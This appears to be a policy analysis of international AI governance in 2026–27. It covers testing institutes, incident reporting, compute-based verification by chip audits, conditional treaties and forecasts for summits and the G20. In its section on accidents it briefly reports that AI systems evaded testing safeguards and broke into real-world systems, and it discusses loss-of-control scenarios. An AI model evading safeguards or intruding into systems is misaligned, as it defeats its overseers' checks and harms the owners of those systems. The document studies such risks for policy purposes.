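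**Assessments and evaluation methods.** A government with a good test for dangerous capabilities can use it whatever its rivals do, which is probably why the network of testing institutes survived the United States' refusal to sign the 2025 Paris statement. Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) agreed on 9 November 2026 to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. However, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's test results, and that nobody yet knows how to make the tests comprehensive. Governments can cooperate despite these problems, but the results are a weak basis for ordering a company to stop.

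Countries can sustain cooperation on computing power and skills because a country promised training places soon knows whether it got them, and the donor spends money without weakening its own security. Demand is also strong. Finland's account of the 23 November summit in Barbados, summarised in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, stressed sharing the benefits of AI more evenly. Advanced chips are the exception, because a donor has to worry about where they end up.

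**Incident reporting.** When a state reports no AI incidents, other states cannot be sure whether it had none or hid one. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival had a serious AI incident last year, and that the rival would report 40% of such incidents. After a year without reports, the chance that the rival hid one is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Silence is therefore somewhat informative, and an actual warning could be very useful. Reporting improves when companies have a legal duty to tell their own governments about incidents, because officials can then pass on what they learn. The November declaration is cautious about reporting, as its signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening it and will explore whether a new mechanism would help.

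In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle passes the most important test, because each state gains by keeping it even if the other cheats. The exception is a government that wants automatic retaliation because it fears a first strike could kill its leaders, which is why the Soviet Union built a partly automated system. The principle should last between Washington and Beijing, but it will be harder to extend to all nine nuclear-armed states or to the warning software that advises leaders.

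Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to sustain because a software update can undo them without other states seeing it, breaking them can bring a military advantage, and states gain little from keeping them. National rules on procurement and legal review can still restrain particular armies, and like-minded states could agree to adopt the same rules, though Russia would probably not join.

On frontier capabilities, the only condition that seems to favour cooperation is the small number of states involved, since the United States and China dominate AI computing. But each government may see a lead as decisive, and neither would gain from holding back alone. Most proposals for firmer agreements try to change those two conditions.

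### Verified and conditional limits on frontier AI

The most detailed proposals start with computing power, because inspectors can count chips and find data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from the nuclear regime. Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would then check whether each government's regulation worked. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

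The chip supply chain makes verifying limits on AI training more plausible. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors also might not need to see a developer's secrets. Under one scheme, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it was computing. Coe and Vaynman's theory calls for this kind of narrow inspection.

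Access to chips is a strong incentive for most countries but a weak one for China, because the United States already restricts sales to China and Chinese companies are building their own chips. The agency Belfield proposes could therefore end up supervising nearly everyone except a main competitor. The plan also assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power, and Belfield accepts that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the plan.

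Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A treaty with a fixed threshold of 10^25 would not cover the new model.

Scholefield and colleagues found proposed starting thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. By Belfield's figures for older models, the lowest would have covered GPT-2, released in 2019, and even the highest would have covered GPT-4, released in 2023. Several authors want states to revise the number regularly, in one case as often as every couple of months, which would be very fast for a treaty.

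Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Above a threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. Governments would find this easier to accept than a fixed cap, because they would give up nothing until the auditors found a problem. The difficulty would come when the auditors found one. American officials would have to let a network with foreign members stop an American company's work on disputed evidence, and Chinese officials would have to accept the same for Chinese companies.

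Much then depends on whether accusers must prove danger or developers must prove safety. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty to cap computing power, would make developers show that their systems are safe. Both rules have drawbacks between rivals. If the accuser must prove danger, a reckless developer can keep going while scientists argue. If the developer must prove safety, a rival's experts can delay it by asking for more proof, and no current test could satisfy them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful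 systems.

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They want UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Estonia and Latvia signed, although neither was on the 2026 REAIM list, as did Kenya and Kazakhstan, which belong to China's WAICO. The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

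The November declaration is more specific and has fewer supporters. The Dutch government lists nine states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, and developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, so each company can still decide when to use these mechanisms.

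### What to expect in 2027

The percentages are judgements, and they are rough.

| Forum | Forecast | Chance | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW experts, 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September | A fuller draft, but no agreement on its legal form | 90% | Consensus by 3 September that it should, or should not, be a protocol |
| UN Global Dialogue, New York, May | A summary by the co-chairs that no state signs | 90% | Governments adopt a negotiated text |
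| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June | A declaration with at least 70 states by the end of July | 70% | No declaration, or a shorter list |
| Manchester Compact, by 31 December | A G20 text on human control of AI that Washington and Beijing both accept | 60% | No such text, or either government stays out |
| US–China dialogue, by 31 December | No joint written limit on frontier training or capabilities | 95% | A published limit that both governments confirm |

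The new mandate for the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) runs until 2028, so no government has to give way in 2027. Russia can keep objecting to the word "binding", and the United States can let it do so. That autumn's UN vote on the annual autonomous weapons resolution will be a better guide to governments' positions. At least 150 states will probably vote in favour, with Russia, Israel and the United States against and China abstaining for a fifth time. A Chinese vote in favour would be the most significant surprise, because it would weaken the view that Beijing supports a ban only while others are blocking one. Treaty supporters will probably wait for the expert group's 2028 report before starting talks outside the CCW.

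The first session of the UN Global Dialogue, in July 2026, ended with what the United Nations describes as the co-chairs' own observations, not a negotiated text. A negotiated text would need the agreement of a US administration that rejects UN governance of AI, and there is little time to win it before the second session. Governments will take a position later, when they decide whether to continue the Dialogue beyond 2027. They will probably extend it (75%), with China in favour and the United States either voting against or distancing itself. If they let it lapse, that would suggest developing countries care less about a UN forum than their speeches imply.

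Switzerland has not promised a declaration from the 2027 Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches". But all four earlier summits produced a declaration, and a host that has budgeted about six million Swiss francs for the event will want a visible result. The easiest model is the New Delhi text, which 86 countries had joined when that summit closed. Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’* reported that the text contained no concrete commitments.

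Whether the United States signs the 2027 Geneva declaration will probably depend on a few words about human rights and UN governance. When the Swiss government first offered to host, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), it hoped to highlight international law and fundamental rights. Neither appears in the August 2026 announcement or in the communications office's outline of the summit, BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". If there is a 60% chance that the final text leaves out human rights and UN governance, and Washington would sign that version with a probability of 80% and the other with a probability of 15%, the overall chance of its signing is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.15), or 54%. China is more likely to sign, at about 80%, since it has signed every civilian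 text except those in Seoul. Britain, the EU, India and Japan will almost certainly sign, as will the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028.

If the US signed a declaration that gives human rights a prominent place, that would be strong evidence against this reasoning, however many states signed.

Some in Switzerland want the summit to produce more than a long list of signatories. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey calls for international rules on extreme risks and independent testing of models, and reports that the government supports a cross-party motion for a more ambitious summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that participants in a consultation favoured practical tools that would remain useful after the summit. The organisers could satisfy both sides with a general declaration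 for all states and a separate text on testing for a smaller group. If the main declaration included rules on extreme risks, the number of signatories would probably fall well below 70.

**The Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on four "guardrails" set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under these, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and AI must serve the public good. The first, human control, is the easiest to agree on, because Washington and Beijing have both endorsed some version of it. Independent checks are the hardest, with about a 20% chance that both governments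 accept a clear commitment to them in 2027.

Eight of the G20's 19 member countries signed either the September call or the November declaration: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. They are the most likely to support a strong compact. Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States are the most likely to weaken it, and the G20 normally works by consensus. It can act without a member, as it did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when it issued a leaders' declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. But Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, so proceeding without the United States again would defeat the purpose.

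*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain would be more convincing in that role if it had already accepted the rules it proposes. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. This order makes some sense, because a national law could put British companies at a disadvantage, but it also means that Britain will be asking others to accept outside checks that no dedicated British statute requires.

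The United States and China have a working dialogue on AI, and the United States has announced an incident channel. Neither arrangement needs other countries to sign on. The most likely written result, at about 50%, is a matching account from each government of how the channel works. A limit on training has a 5% chance because each government would have to trust checks that do not yet exist, and most of that 5% comes from the possibility that a serious accident leads to a limit.

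### Would an accident change this?

Some researchers think the forecast is too pessimistic because it treats the fear of accidents as fixed. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that credible international change could follow an AI crisis, provided that governments have already prepared treaty frameworks and agreed on red lines. They would need to do this beforehand because the political will may last only weeks.

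Events in the autumn of 2026 give the argument some support. The September call cited AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. Over the next ten weeks, governments issued the Paris declaration, held the Barbados summit and heard Burnham's proposal. These texts are more specific about dangerous models than anything since Seoul. But most of the governments that responded to the alarm have no leading developer to restrain.

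Fast progress could also discourage rivals from cooperating, by making later cooperation matter less to them. An AI system that accidentally breaks into a foreign network also looks much like an attack. When hackers struck Britain's work and pensions ministry in November, Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools. His government called for an international agreement and announced investigations and stronger cyber defences. It can strengthen those defences without other countries.

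The argument that fear can lead to cooperation is strongest for an accident that clearly results from a loss of control, harms both the United States and China, and leaves no enemy to blame. If the two countries then published a shared limit within a year, the critics would have been right. If they only set up another hotline and increased their defence budgets, that would suggest the critics had overestimated the effect of fear.

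### Do broad declarations crowd out deeper deals?

Another objection is that the summits themselves hinder cooperation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in a RUSI article that Bletchley worked because it concentrated on frontier AI and extreme risks, leaving wider questions to bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G20. Velasco and colleagues warn that a wider agenda would bring in many more technology companies and entangle the talks in disputes over issues such as social media regulation. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals partly because its scope was clear. They recommend two tracks, one for a core group of states with advanced AI, joined by the leading laboratories, and one for everyone else.

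The Seoul risk thresholds disappeared after the agenda widened, which fits this objection. Yet Britain, Canada, France and Japan all signed the broad New Delhi declaration and then the narrower Paris one nine months later, so signing the first did not make them unwilling to sign the second. The United States and China opened their own dialogue in the same year that both signed in New Delhi. Broad summits do take up leaders' attention, however, and leaders may leave feeling that they have dealt with the problem.

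The Geneva organisers could test this by holding a separate meeting on extreme risks with the United States, China and the main developers, while still collecting signatures for a general text. If they drop that meeting because it might reduce the number of signatures, the critics will have a strong case for moving the subject to a smaller forum.
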